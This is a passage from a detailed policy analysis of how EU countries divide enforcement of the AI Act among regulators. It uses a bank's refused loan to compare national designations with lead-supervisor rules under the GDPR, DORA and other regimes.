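Most countries have chosen the distributed model. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026), written for the ADAPT Centre, an Irish research centre, maps the 27 EU countries plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Published on 1 September, it classes 20 of the 30 countries (67%) as distributed, 8 (26.7%) as centralised and 2 as undecided. It covers 72 bodies, 60 of them backed by a primary source such as a law or decree.

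Some of the classifications are debatable. Germany and the Netherlands count as centralised, but Germany's main AI regulator calls the country's system hybrid, and a Dutch draft law of April 2026 proposes ten sectoral authorities. Counting both as distributed would raise the distributed share to 73%. Austria, Belgium and Estonia also count as centralised, although the Future of Life Institute found in June that none had appointed an authority, so the percentages include plans as well as laws.

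Counts of the authorities differ widely. Pinto (2025), in *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, compared the plans of 14 EU countries and found between 1 and 13 market surveillance authorities in each. In *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, the law firm CMS instead counted the authorities that countries had notified to the European Commission.

The two figures are compatible because they measure different things. Pinto left out existing product inspectorates unless a country's AI law or draft named them. The 2,000 are mostly such inspectorates, which became responsible for AI in the products they already inspect. They cover 38 product categories, including toys, lifts and fertilisers, and few will ever deal with credit scoring. CMS's examples include Greece's recycling agency and a regional trade inspectorate in Madeira.

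CMS also counts 208 fundamental rights authorities, from one each in Hungary and Latvia to 20 each in Belgium, Germany and Spain. It adds the two figures to get more than 2,200 authorities that it says can interpret and enforce the Act. That overstates the problem, because fundamental rights authorities can obtain documents under the AI Act but do not enforce it. The total is also a poor measure of the burden on any one firm, since a bank that lends in one country deals with a handful of these bodies.

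### Most countries missed the deadline

EU countries had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025. Pinto found that, as of 23 July, 21 of the 27 had not put an implementing law before parliament and 13 had not announced their choice. Only Denmark and Lithuania completed the legal steps on time.

Pinto gives three reasons for the delays. In France, authorities reportedly could not agree on who should get which powers. Luxembourg's parliament was still examining a bill. In Germany, an early election slowed the work. Pinto relied on public documents, often in machine translation, so the study could have missed unpublished government decisions.

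In March 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a note by the European Parliament's research service, reported that the European Commission's list of single points of contact, *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, had entries for 8 of the 27 countries. Three of the eight entries, including Spain's, are marked as awaiting a final national decision. The list is a poor measure of which countries had finished designating their authorities, because it had no entry for Denmark or Finland, whose laws were already in force.

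By the Future of Life Institute's count, nine EU countries had designated both their market surveillance authorities and the authorities that approve certification bodies as of 17 June 2026. Twelve had done so partly and six had designated none. Germany's law followed in late July, almost a year after the deadline, bringing the total to at least ten. The Commission may open infringement proceedings against countries that miss the deadline.

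The delay in naming market surveillance authorities matters less for credit scoring, because the high-risk duties start only in December 2027. But the Act's bans already apply, and a country without a market surveillance authority has nobody to enforce them. All 27 countries have named their fundamental rights authorities, but where there is no market surveillance authority to pass on requests for documents, the equality body has to rely on its powers under national law.

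### The refused loan in four countries

| Country | State of the law | Credit scoring by a bank | CV screening by a bank | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | In force since 29 July 2026 | BaFin | Bundesnetzagentur | Bundesnetzagentur |
| Ireland | Authorities designated in 2025; new Act signed in 2026 | Central Bank of Ireland | Another of the 15 authorities | AI Office of Ireland |
| Spain | Still a draft in June 2026 | Unsettled; by default the Banco de España | AESIA | AESIA |
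| Italy | In force since 10 October 2025 | Banca d'Italia | National Cybersecurity Agency | National Cybersecurity Agency |

Whether a country centralises supervision makes little difference to who oversees the bank's loan system, because the Act assigns it to the financial supervisor by default. Centralisation does affect who oversees the bank's other systems and what the coordinator can demand.

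**Germany.** The Bundestag's implementing law, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), makes the Bundesnetzagentur the authority wherever the law names no other. The agency also regulates networks such as telecoms and energy, its older work. Bundesnetzagentur (2026) stresses that companies in regulated sectors keep their existing contacts. For a bank, that contact is BaFin, the federal financial supervisor, even if the European Central Bank oversees the bank's soundness.

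BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, has a wider remit than the AI Act gives financial regulators by default, since it isn't limited to high-risk systems. Reuters reports in *Germany's financial watchdog to monitor AI use at banks and insurers* that BaFin will also check that firms are open about customer chatbots and do not use banned practices. BaFin would probably supervise a bank's fraud detection too, whereas the EU default assigns it to a general authority.

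The AI Act does not define "financial institution", but the German law lists 25 kinds of firm, including banks, insurers, payment institutions and crypto service providers. Credit agencies are not on the list, so the Bundesnetzagentur would supervise SCHUFA's scores.

BaFin is responsible only for AI systems in "direct connection" with a regulated financial activity. According to Jens Obermöller, a BaFin director-general quoted in PYMNTS's *German Financial Regulator BaFin to Monitor Banks' AI Use*, BaFin steps in when a firm uses AI for activities that need its authorisation. Lending needs a licence and recruitment does not, so a bank's CV screening goes to the Bundesnetzagentur.

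Two groups wanted supervision to be less divided. Deutsche Kreditwirtschaft, which represents the German banking associations, welcomed BaFin's role but complained in March 2026 that the draft still split responsibility for banks between BaFin and the Bundesnetzagentur. The Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, asked for the word "direct" to be removed from the draft, according to a Deutscher Bundestag paper. The final law kept the word.

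The Bundesnetzagentur can't overrule BaFin. Its coordination centre gives expert help on request and works towards consistent answers to legal questions that several authorities share. Its firmer powers are procedural:

- authorities must normally send their reports under the AI Act through the Bundesnetzagentur, on its forms, although BaFin may report directly if there are legal obstacles;
- they must send it a copy of each complaint they handle, and pass on complaints that belong to someone else;
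- BaFin needs its agreement, and that of the cybersecurity authority, on the criteria for testing the cybersecurity of high-risk systems.

Only the last of these lets the coordinator block something, and it concerns general criteria, not the outcome of a case. Each authority imposes fines in its own area. If the Bundesnetzagentur suspects a breach involving AI used in federal tax administration, it needs the Finance Ministry's consent to act, and if they do not agree in time, the ministry takes over the case. The law has no such tie-break for BaFin, perhaps because it gives BaFin a separate remit.

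German data protection authorities have a weaker position than they wanted. According to a policy paper by the Weizenbaum-Institut, a Berlin research institute, the ministry justified passing over the federal data protection commissioner in its draft partly by saying that data protection authorities lack experience with product regulation. Pinto reports that those authorities called an earlier draft a "massive weakening of fundamental rights". The final law requires market surveillance authorities to involve the data protection authorities when a case touches their remit, but it does not require anyone to follow their view.

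The applicant may still find the data protection authority more useful. *German banks and insurers warned to avoid AI shortcomings* (Boguslawski and Coyle, 2026) reports that BaFin can impose fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover in extreme cases. But if a bank fails to give an applicant the explanation that the AI Act requires for a decision based on a high-risk system, the German maximum is €50,000. By contrast, a large bank that withholds information about an automated decision could be fined up to 4% of turnover under the GDPR.

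The government must review this division of work by late January 2028. That is about eight weeks after the high-risk duties start, so the review will have almost no credit scoring cases to draw on. A further review is due by July 2029.

**Ireland.** A 2025 Irish regulation designated 15 existing bodies, which an editorial in The Irish Times (2026) describes as spreading the burden widely. The bank deals with fewer of them because the Central Bank of Ireland, already both the prudential and the conduct supervisor, now also enforces the AI Act for credit scoring. Apart from the European Central Bank's role at the largest banks, the refused loan concerns only the Central Bank, the Data Protection Commission and the equality body.

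Ireland's government appointed the chair and board of a new AI Office in August (The Irish Times, *Government appoints chairwoman and board of new AI body*, 2026). The office's announced task is to coordinate how Ireland applies the Act. It could therefore bring the Central Bank and the Data Protection Commission together over a scoring system, but a coordinating role alone does not give it the power to overrule either.

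The new office's legal basis is a bill that the president recently signed, according to the notice *President Connolly signs the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*. Irish ministers often bring an Act into force in stages, so some of its provisions may not apply yet. The Central Bank's role is based on the 2025 regulation and does not depend on the new office.

**Spain.** Spain created a specialised AI agency, AESIA, in 2023, before the AI Act was final. AESIA is the usual example of centralisation, but it is not the only authority involved. According to CMS, the draft Spanish law makes AESIA responsible for most of the Act's bans, its transparency rules and the high-risk uses in points 1 to 5 of Annex III. Point 5 includes credit scoring, so by that summary AESIA would supervise a bank's loan-scoring system. However, the AI Act by default assigns banks' credit scoring to the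 financial supervisor, and the Future of Life Institute reports that sectoral authorities will share the work in Spain.

The Banco de España is therefore the more likely authority. The bank's CV screening falls under point 4 and would go to AESIA. Until the law passes, AESIA's status as a contact point gives it no power to settle the matter.

Italy's Law 132 of 2025 made the National Cybersecurity Agency the main market surveillance authority for AI. It also names the Banca d'Italia as the supervisor for banks, CONSOB for securities markets and IVASS for insurance. The Banca d'Italia therefore examines the AI a bank uses to decide on loans. The cybersecurity agency examines the AI the same bank uses to screen CVs, although unfair hiring has little to do with cybersecurity.

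The agency is also Italy's single point of contact, but that role doesn't give it authority over the Banca d'Italia. Pinto notes that the AI Act as first adopted mentioned single points of contact only four times and never explicitly defined their tasks. Italy gave its data protection authority no enforcement role under the Act.

### Three divisions of work outside the EU

The United Kingdom has no general AI law. In a 2023 white paper, the government asked existing regulators to apply five principles, including fairness and transparency, under the powers they already had. If a bank uses AI to refuse a loan, the Prudential Regulation Authority oversees the bank's financial soundness, and the Financial Conduct Authority oversees how it treats customers. The data protection regulator covers the use of personal data, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission covers discrimination.

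No UK body does the job of an EU market surveillance authority, so the vendor of a scoring system is largely outside UK regulators' reach unless it also handles applicants' data. If ten lenders buy the same faulty product, supervisors may have to find the fault through the lenders. UK law ranks the two financial regulators in one situation. The Prudential Regulation Authority can direct the Financial Conduct Authority not to take a step that would threaten financial stability or make a bank fail in a way that harms the financial system. It has no such power over the other two regulators, and the regulators otherwise coordinate by agreement and through a voluntary forum.

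In the United States, the division depends on the lender's charter and size as well as on the subject. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervises national banks, while the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation supervises state banks together with the states. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau oversees compliance with consumer law at banks with more than $10 billion in assets. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender to give a refused applicant specific reasons, whatever model it used. If any of these agencies has reason to believe that a lender engages in a pattern or practice of discrimination, it must refer the case to the Justice Department.

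US states also enforce their own laws. In *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009), a case that began with New York's inquiry into possible discrimination in mortgage lending, the US Supreme Court held that a state attorney general could sue a national bank under state fair-lending law but could not use his own subpoenas to inspect it. A state must therefore build its case against such a bank largely without the access a supervisor has. Lenders without a national charter have less protection from state investigations. In July 2025, Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender, over claims that included unfair outcomes from its AI underwriting.

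Federal pre-emption, by which federal law displaces state law, could remove some of these enforcers. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump directed the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and asked for a proposal for federal legislation. An executive order cannot itself repeal a state law, so banks must comply with state laws until an act of Congress, a valid federal rule or a court ruling overrides them. Federal banking law already displaces state consumer finance laws that significantly interfere with national banks' powers.

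South Korea passed a general AI law but, unlike the EU, put a ministry in charge of enforcing it. Under the AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, the Ministry of Science and ICT supervises "high-impact" AI, which includes loan screening. A company can ask the ministry whether its system qualifies as high-impact. The ministry can investigate and order corrections, but the maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000). The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

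Korea's financial authorities keep their own powers over banks and enforce the Credit Information Act, which already lets people ask for an explanation of an automated credit assessment. The Personal Information Protection Commission enforces general data protection law, and the National Human Rights Commission can investigate discrimination and make recommendations. A Korean bank can therefore face questions about the same scoring model from both an AI ministry and a financial supervisor. Most EU banks avoid this because the same authority supervises both their AI and their finances.

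## Rules that choose a single lead supervisor

Most EU countries divide supervision by sector, but this still leaves cases that several authorities could fairly claim. A lead rule assigns each such case to one of them. Four such rules operate in Europe: the GDPR's one-stop shop, DORA's rule for large technology suppliers, the coordinator for financial conglomerates, and the UK's arrangement for competition cases. Legislators designed none of them for AI, but the first two already cover parts of a bank's loan system.

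### The GDPR's one-stop shop

The GDPR provides for a lead authority only when processing is cross-border. Processing is cross-border when a company handles personal data through offices in more than one EU country, or through a single EU office in a way that substantially affects people in several. Under Article 56, the lead is the data protection authority of the country where the company has its main establishment. That is normally its head office in the EU, unless another EU office decides why and how to process the data and has the power to carry out those decisions.

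Suppose a bank run from Paris uses one scoring system in its French, Belgian and Spanish branches. An applicant rejected by the Madrid branch can complain to the Spanish authority, but the French authority leads because the bank decides in Paris how the scoring works. The Spanish authority becomes a "concerned" authority with a right to object.

Many loan refusals never go through this procedure. A bank that lends in only one country usually has no cross-border processing. Banks also often work abroad through subsidiaries, and a Spanish subsidiary that runs its own scoring would answer to the Spanish authority. Under Article 55, the lead rule does not apply when private bodies process data because a law obliges them to. Since the Consumer Credit Directive obliges lenders to assess creditworthiness, a bank that bases its scoring on that duty might have to deal with each national authority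 separately. A company also has no lead authority if none of its EU offices makes the relevant decisions, according to a February 2024 opinion from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB).

Where there is a lead, Articles 60 and 65 set out the procedure:

1. The lead investigates and sends the other authorities a draft decision.
2. They have four weeks to make a "relevant and reasoned" objection. It must concern whether the company broke the GDPR or whether the proposed measure complies with it. The draft binds any authority that stays silent.
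3. The lead can revise the draft, which gives the others two more weeks to object, or refer the dispute to the EDPB.
4. The EDPB has one month to decide by a two-thirds majority, or two months if the matter is complex. If it fails, a simple majority is enough during the following two weeks.
5. The lead issues the final decision within a month and must follow the EDPB on the disputed points.

The lead's colleagues can therefore outvote it, and they have done so in large cases. Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads for many US technology companies because their EU head offices are in Ireland. It proposed to fine WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million. Other authorities objected, the EDPB told the Irish regulator to reassess the amount, and in September 2021 it fined WhatsApp €225 million. In two cases about advertising on Facebook and Instagram, the Irish regulator accepted in its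 draft decisions that Meta could in principle rely on its contract with users to show them personalised ads. The EDPB disagreed, and the fines reached €390 million in total.

The lead has more power at the start of a case, because it decides how widely and how fast to investigate. Other authorities have no formal say until the lead sends them a draft decision, which they can object to. In May 2018, a French digital rights group complained about LinkedIn to the French authority, which passed the complaint to the Irish authority, the lead authority in the case. The Irish authority sent out its draft decision in July 2024, more than six years later. No other authority objected, and the Irish authority issued its final decision that October, with a fine of €310 million.

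Figures on the backlog vary with what people count. In 2021, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, reported that 98% of the major cross-border cases sent to Ireland were unresolved. A year later, the Irish authority said it had concluded 65% of the cross-border complaints it had handled as lead since 2018. The authority's figure covers complaints of every size, including those that ended in an amicable settlement, so both figures can be right. The authority also said that 86% of the complaints concerned ten companies.

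Across the EU, the European Commission's 2024 review of the GDPR counted almost 2,400 case entries in the authorities' shared system, around 1,500 draft decisions and 990 final decisions that found a breach. The gap between entries and drafts overstates the backlog, because some cases end without a draft.

An authority that can't wait can use the emergency procedure in Article 66 to take measures in its own country for up to three months. Norway's authority did this in July 2023 to stop Meta's behavioural advertising there, and in October the EDPB told the Irish authority to impose a ban across the European Economic Area. The procedure requires an urgent need to protect people's rights, so it would be better suited to a scoring system that was wrongly refusing thousands of applicants than to a single disputed score.

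McCann FitzGerald's *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement* puts the mechanism's poor record down to differences between national procedures. The regulation in question, (EU) 2025/2518, has been in force since 1 January 2026, but Matheson's *New era for cross border GDPR enforcement* says that it covers only cases opened or lodged after 2 April 2027. Its main deadlines are:

- six weeks for the authority that receives a complaint to pass it to the presumed lead, with the EDPB available to settle disagreements about who leads, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains;
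- 15 months for the lead to submit a draft decision, or 12 months under a simplified procedure;
- up to 12 more months in the most complex cases.

The longest limit is therefore 27 months, a little over a third of the time the LinkedIn draft took. The regulation should also help the other authorities prepare their objections. The European Parliament's *Further specifying procedural rules* describes an electronic cooperation file, based on the Parliament's position, that would give them more information. The regulation does not give the lead more investigators, however, and a lead short of staff may meet its deadlines by investigating less.

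### DORA's lead overseer

DORA's lead rule applies to technology companies on which much of EU finance depends. Each year, the European Banking Authority (EBA), the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) decide which suppliers are critical in this sense. A bank's small software vendor does not get a lead overseer, however important it is to that bank.

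The agencies start from registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts. According to the European Supervisory Authorities' *Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA): Oversight of critical third-party providers* (2025), a guide to the system, they then apply 11 criteria, six of them quantitative. The criteria cover the damage a failure would do, the importance of the supplier's customers, how far critical functions depend on the supplier, and how easily customers could replace it. The supplier has six weeks to respond. A supplier that the agencies leave out can pay €50,000 to apply to join and gets an answer within six months, according to the EBA's *DORA oversight*.

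Under the European Union's *Article 31 Designation of critical ICT third-party service providers* (2022), the lead is the agency whose supervised firms hold the largest share of total assets among the supplier's financial customers. For example, if a supplier's customers were banks with €6 trillion in assets, insurers with €3 trillion and investment firms with €1 trillion, the European Banking Authority would lead because the banks hold 60% of the total. If banks with €4 trillion in assets left for a competitor, the remaining banks would hold €2 trillion, less than the insurers, and the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority would lead instead.

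The formula adds up customers' total assets and ignores how much they buy from the supplier. As worded, it counts a bank that uses the supplier for a minor internal tool as much as an equally large bank that relies on it for all its lending. The formula is a crude measure of who has most at stake, but it is easy to apply and hard for the supplier to manipulate. The formula also matters less than it might because the three agencies have put their overseers in a single directorate, which has worked as one team since October 2024.

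The lead overseer can demand information, open investigations and inspect premises. Before it adopts recommendations, it coordinates with the other two agencies and consults the Oversight Forum, which includes senior staff from national supervisors. These staff can argue against a draft there, but DORA has no equivalent of the GDPR's formal objection and binding vote. The supplier gets 30 days to show how a recommendation would affect customers outside finance.

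The recommendations are not binding. A supplier that rejects one must explain why, and if the overseers find the explanation insufficient, they must publish the supplier's name and the nature of the problem. If a supplier withholds information or obstructs an investigation, Article 35 lets the overseers impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. They can't impose this penalty for refusing to follow a recommendation.

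Stronger pressure has to come through the supplier's customers. As a last resort, national supervisors can require a bank to suspend or end its use of the service. This threat is weakened by the fact that a supplier is on the list partly because its customers can't easily replace it. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) also reports doubts about how much control regulators will have over cloud providers, even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries.

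The current list dates from November 2025. ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) names 19 companies, which fall roughly into four groups:

- cloud and software: Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle and SAP;
- IT services: Accenture, Capgemini, Kyndryl, NTT DATA and Tata Consultancy Services;
- networks and data centres: Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Equinix, InterXion and Orange;
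- financial data and software: Bloomberg, Fidelity National Information Services and LSEG Data and Risk.

According to *DORA* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis, the list omits some suppliers that arguably meet the criteria. It cites Cloudflare, which isn't on the list but caused a global outage the day the agencies published it. Morgan Lewis suggests that the overseers could reach such companies through the subcontracting procedures of the suppliers they do oversee.

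Specialist AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI aren't on the list either. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December indicated that such companies were likely to meet the criteria in future. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said that AI companies had expressed interest in joining, but he gave no timetable. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) also reports that officials signalled DORA could eventually cover them.

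A developer could qualify without selling anything directly to a bank. Article 31 counts indirect reliance through subcontractors, so a language model inside another company's lending software adds to its developer's score if the lending is a critical function. The agencies would need to know about that link, but banks' registers may be less reliable further down the supply chain.

If the agencies designated a model developer, it would gain a lead overseer under DORA, possibly the EBA, in addition to the AI Office, which already oversees its general-purpose models under the AI Act. As lead overseer, the EBA would look at outages, security and subcontracting, but it would have no mandate under DORA to examine whether a bank's AI system treated loan applicants fairly.

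The UK chose joint oversight for the same kind of company. Reuters' *UK to regulate cloud service providers Microsoft, Google and others* reports that the government designated Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle as critical suppliers to finance in July. Wraight (2026) reports in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* that five more followed in November, all under the joint oversight of three regulators. There is too little experience with either approach to tell whether suppliers respond better to one lead supervisor or to three regulators acting together.

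### The coordinator for financial conglomerates

A financial conglomerate is a group with significant business both in insurance and in banking or investment services. Directive 2002/87/EC requires one of the authorities that supervise the group's parts to act as its coordinator. As a rule, a sector counts as significant if its shares of the group's financial assets and capital requirements average more than 10%. Both sectors also count as significant if the smaller one has a balance sheet above €6 billion.

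The coordinator is normally the authority that supervises the company at the top of the group. If a bank owns an insurer, the bank's supervisor coordinates. For the euro area's largest banks, that is the European Central Bank. If an unregulated holding company is at the top, the coordinator under the directive is generally the supervisor of the group's most important financial sector. The authorities can agree on a different coordinator after giving the group a chance to comment.

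The coordinator collects information, plans joint work and assesses the group's capital, concentrations of risk and internal controls. It can take measures against a holding company, but it has no powers over the regulated firms beyond those it already has as their supervisor. If it finds a problem in the insurer, it informs the insurance supervisor, which decides what to do. The other authorities don't need a procedure for objecting, because the coordinator can't decide for them.

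For example, a group might use one set of customer data both to score loan applicants and to price life insurance. The coordinator is well placed to notice that an error in the data would hurt both businesses. It can ask the group to explain its controls, but if the coordinator is the banking supervisor, it can't order the insurer to change its prices.

Coordination of this kind can fail when the stakes are high. Fortis was a Belgian-Dutch banking and insurance group whose supervision the Belgian regulator coordinated. In late September 2008, the Belgian, Dutch and Luxembourg governments agreed on a joint rescue. Within a week, the Dutch state had instead bought the group's Dutch businesses for €16.8 billion. The case shows that a coordinator can do little once national interests diverge, but it is little evidence of how well the supervisors shared information, because governments and their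 funding determined the outcome.

### Shared competition powers in the UK

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces the bans on anti-competitive agreements and abuse of a dominant position. Several sector regulators can enforce the same bans in their own industries. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has had these powers for financial services since April 2015. If several lenders used the same pricing software and it led them to align their interest rates, either the CMA or the FCA could open a case.

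Regulations from 2014 require the authorities to settle who takes a case before any of them uses its formal powers. They choose the authority best placed to act, considering for example which one knows the industry and whether the conduct affects other sectors. If they can't agree, the CMA decides. Once a case is assigned, the other authorities must stay out of it unless the authorities agree to transfer it. The CMA can also take over a regulator's case if that would promote competition for consumers' benefit.

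Objections therefore come at the start and concern which authority should take the case. Once an authority has the case, it decides whether the firms broke the law and what they must pay. The other regulators have no vote, but the firms can appeal to a specialist tribunal.

The rule prevents duplication, but it has produced few cases. In the first ten years after the powers took effect in 2000, sector regulators found a breach of competition law only twice. The FCA issued its first such decision, against asset managers, only in February 2019. Sector regulators can often fix a problem faster through a firm's licence, and Parliament responded in 2013 by strengthening their duty to consider competition law first. With so few cases to allocate, the lack of public disputes is weak evidence that the rule works well.

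The largest recent financial case was also slow, even though a single authority led it. In 2018, the CMA, not the FCA, opened an investigation into bank traders who had shared sensitive information about UK government bonds. It fined four banks a total of £104.5 million in February 2025, more than six years later.

### One law or several

| Rule | What the authorities enforce | What the lead settles for the others |
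|---|---|---|
| GDPR one-stop shop | The same law in different countries | The whole decision, unless others object and the EDPB rules against the lead |
| DORA lead overseer | The same law for different kinds of financial firm | What to recommend to the supplier, but not what banks must do about it |
| Conglomerate coordinator | Banking and insurance law, both concerned with financial soundness | The assessment of the group as a whole |
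| UK competition powers | The same law in different industries | The whole case |

Lead authorities have the most power where all the candidate regulators enforce the same law. When the Spanish data protection authority leaves a case to its French counterpart, it gives up control of the investigation, but an applicant in Madrid still gets a decision under the GDPR.

The refused loan is different because nobody would decide whether the bank discriminated if the equality body had to accept a financial supervisor's decision under banking law. A lead whose decision bound the other supervisors would have to apply all the laws itself, or some would go unapplied. Applying them all would require new legal powers and staff who understand default models, data protection and discrimination equally well.

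EU law also limits how far legislators could go in naming a lead supervisor. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights subjects data protection to control by an independent authority (quoted in Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius, *The European Union general data protection regulation*, 2019). The Court of Justice of the European Union has read that independence strictly and doesn't allow other public bodies to direct a data protection authority's work. A statute that let a financial supervisor close a GDPR case would probably not survive a legal challenge.

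Some of DORA's critical suppliers also fall under NIS 2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive. For these suppliers, Recital 91 of DORA, reproduced in Hk's *Preamble 91 To 106, Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)*, relies on voluntary consultation with the NIS 2 authorities to avoid duplicate measures. The three financial agencies must coordinate among themselves, but neither they nor the cybersecurity authorities can impose a common decision on the other.

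Legislators could therefore apply strong lead rules to AI where all the supervisors enforce the same law. Marcelin contrasts the GDPR's one-stop shop with the AI Act's mainly national enforcement of the rules on AI systems. If the Paris bank used its scoring system in three countries, legislators could make the French market surveillance authority the lead for all three and let the other countries' authorities object. The AI Office already has more than a lead role over the systems it covers, because its competence is exclusive. Where supervisors enforce different laws, the closest model is the conglomerate coordinator, which has the least power of the four.

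### What a single lead gains and loses

The main benefit is that a firm has one case file and gets one decision. LinkedIn received a single GDPR decision for the whole European Economic Area, where it might otherwise have faced some 30 authorities with different views on the same practices. Customers can benefit too, because a lead overseer acting for thousands of financial firms can inspect Amazon's data centres in more depth than a small bank realistically could. Morgan Lewis warns that suppliers may use this oversight to argue for giving their customers weaker rights of control.

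The drawback of a single lead is that everyone depends on its pace and priorities. When the Irish data protection authority was slow, complainants in Vienna or Paris had to wait too. DORA addresses part of this problem by charging suppliers fees that cover the full cost of their oversight, so the budget can grow with the number of suppliers on the list. Data protection authorities depend mostly on national budgets, and a country has little reason to pay for investigations that mainly benefit people elsewhere.

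Critics of the one-stop shop also suspect that a lead may go easy on companies that bring its country jobs and tax revenue. The fines for WhatsApp and Meta rose several-fold after other authorities objected, which could reflect such leniency or an honest disagreement about a new law. The way a rule picks the lead affects the risk. Under the GDPR, a company can influence which authority leads by choosing where to put its head office. Under DORA, the choice depends on the assets of the company's customers, and in UK competition law the authorities decide among themselves.

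A bank would have no such choice if its financial supervisor led on the refused loan, but the supervisor would have a conflict of interest. A large GDPR fine would reduce the capital the supervisor wants the bank to keep, so a supervisor that made the final decision might prefer a quiet correction to a public penalty. That could be sensible for a weak bank, but it would do little for the applicants the bank had already turned away.

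A lead supervisor may also lack expertise in some of the law it enforces. The FCA knew the financial industry well in 2015 but still took almost four years to issue its first decision under competition law. Legal power alone didn't produce quick enforcement in an unfamiliar field, though one slow start doesn't prove that financial supervisors would handle discrimination badly.

For the refused loan, a lead supervisor with a more limited role would avoid most of these problems. The financial supervisor could keep the shared file on the scoring system, ask the bank for each document once and agree a timetable with the other authorities, much as a conglomerate coordinator does. The bank would save time on paperwork, but it could still receive a separate decision from each authority. Each authority would also need the right to go to the bank directly if the file didn't arrive on time, so that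 a slow coordinator couldn't hold up the others.

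## Duties to consult, memoranda of understanding and regulator forums

Two authorities that share a file can still read the same law differently. A financial supervisor sometimes has to interpret the GDPR to decide a case under banking law, and only the courts can overrule both it and the data protection authority. EU case law imposes a duty to consult in such situations, and the AI Act adds some narrower duties. Authorities cover the rest through their own agreements and forums.

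### The duty to consult after the Facebook case

In February 2019, the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, ordered Facebook's owner, now called Meta, to stop requiring German users to let it collect data about their activity outside Facebook. It considered this an abuse of a dominant position, largely because the processing conflicted with the GDPR. But the Bundeskartellamt does not enforce the GDPR, and Meta's lead data protection authority is Irish. Meta sued, and a court in Düsseldorf asked the CJEU whether a competition authority may find that a company's data processing conflicts with the GDPR.

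In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the CJEU held that it may, if it needs the finding to establish the abuse. No EU law set out how the two kinds of authority should cooperate, so the court relied on sincere cooperation, the treaty principle that the EU and its member states must assist each other in applying EU law. The ruling, as reproduced in *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement* (2023), an entry in the case-law database of the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, sets these conditions:

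1. If a data protection authority has already decided on the company's terms, or on similar ones, the competition authority cannot depart from that decision.
2. The competition authority must consult if it doubts what the decision covers, or if the data protection authority is examining the same or similar terms. It must also consult if there is no case or decision yet and it believes the terms breach the GDPR.
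3. The consultation should settle its doubts, or establish whether it has to wait for the data protection authority's decision.
4. If it receives no objection, or no reply within a reasonable time, it may continue.

The competition authority can still draw its own conclusions under competition law. Parona (2024), in *Addressing the Interplay Between Competition Law and Data Protection Law*, reads the judgment as a move from separate to complementary enforcement.

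The refused loan could raise the same problem. The Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules have applied since 20 November, forbids lenders to assess creditworthiness using the special categories of data in Article 9 of the GDPR. The bank's system might read an applicant's account statement that shows a trade union subscription and a donation to a mosque. The conduct supervisor would then have to decide whether such payments count as data on union membership and religion before it could decide whether the bank broke the directive. In the Meta case, the CJEU read Article 9 broadly, holding that it covers data about website visits if the data reveal this kind of information.

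If the Meta rules apply, the supervisor should first look for a decision on the bank's use of account statements. If the data protection authority has classed the payments as special category data, the supervisor cannot find otherwise, but it still decides what follows under consumer credit law. The supervisor must consult the data protection authority if that authority has an open case, or if there is no open case but the supervisor suspects a breach. For a bank that runs its scoring from Paris, the same applies to decisions of the French lead authority.

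There are good reasons to think the duty extends this far. Sincere cooperation applies to all national authorities, whatever law they enforce. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), adopted in September, already apply it to the authorities that enforce the Digital Services Act. The EDPB thinks they and data protection authorities should consult each other whenever one examines conduct under the other's law. That is a regulator's interpretation, and a court could take a narrower one.

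Several points remain open for AI:

- **What a decision covers.** The CJEU dealt with standard contract terms, which stay the same until the company rewrites them. A bank may retrain its scoring system every few months, and it is unclear when the new version is different enough for an old decision to stop applying.
- **How long to wait.** "Reasonable time" has no number attached. A data protection authority could reply within a week that it wants to decide first, and then take years, as the Irish authority did with LinkedIn.
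- **Whether the finding is necessary.** The conduct supervisor needs the GDPR to apply the directive's ban. A prudential supervisor that only checks how well the score predicts default has a weaker claim to rule on data protection.
- **Whether the duty runs both ways.** The CJEU did not have to decide whether a data protection authority must consult the market surveillance authority before it interprets the AI Act.
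- **Whether it reaches EU bodies.** *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, a commentary in the journal *European Papers*, sees reason to believe that the same reasoning could apply to the European Commission. That would bring in its AI Office.

### What the AI Act requires

Under the 2024 text of Article 77, the equality body could demand documents directly from the bank or the vendor, as long as it told the market surveillance authority. Since the July amendments, it makes its request through that authority, which in the loan case is normally the financial supervisor. If the equality body needs the material for its mandate, the supervisor must grant access, in accessible language and a machine-readable format, and obtain anything missing "without undue delay".

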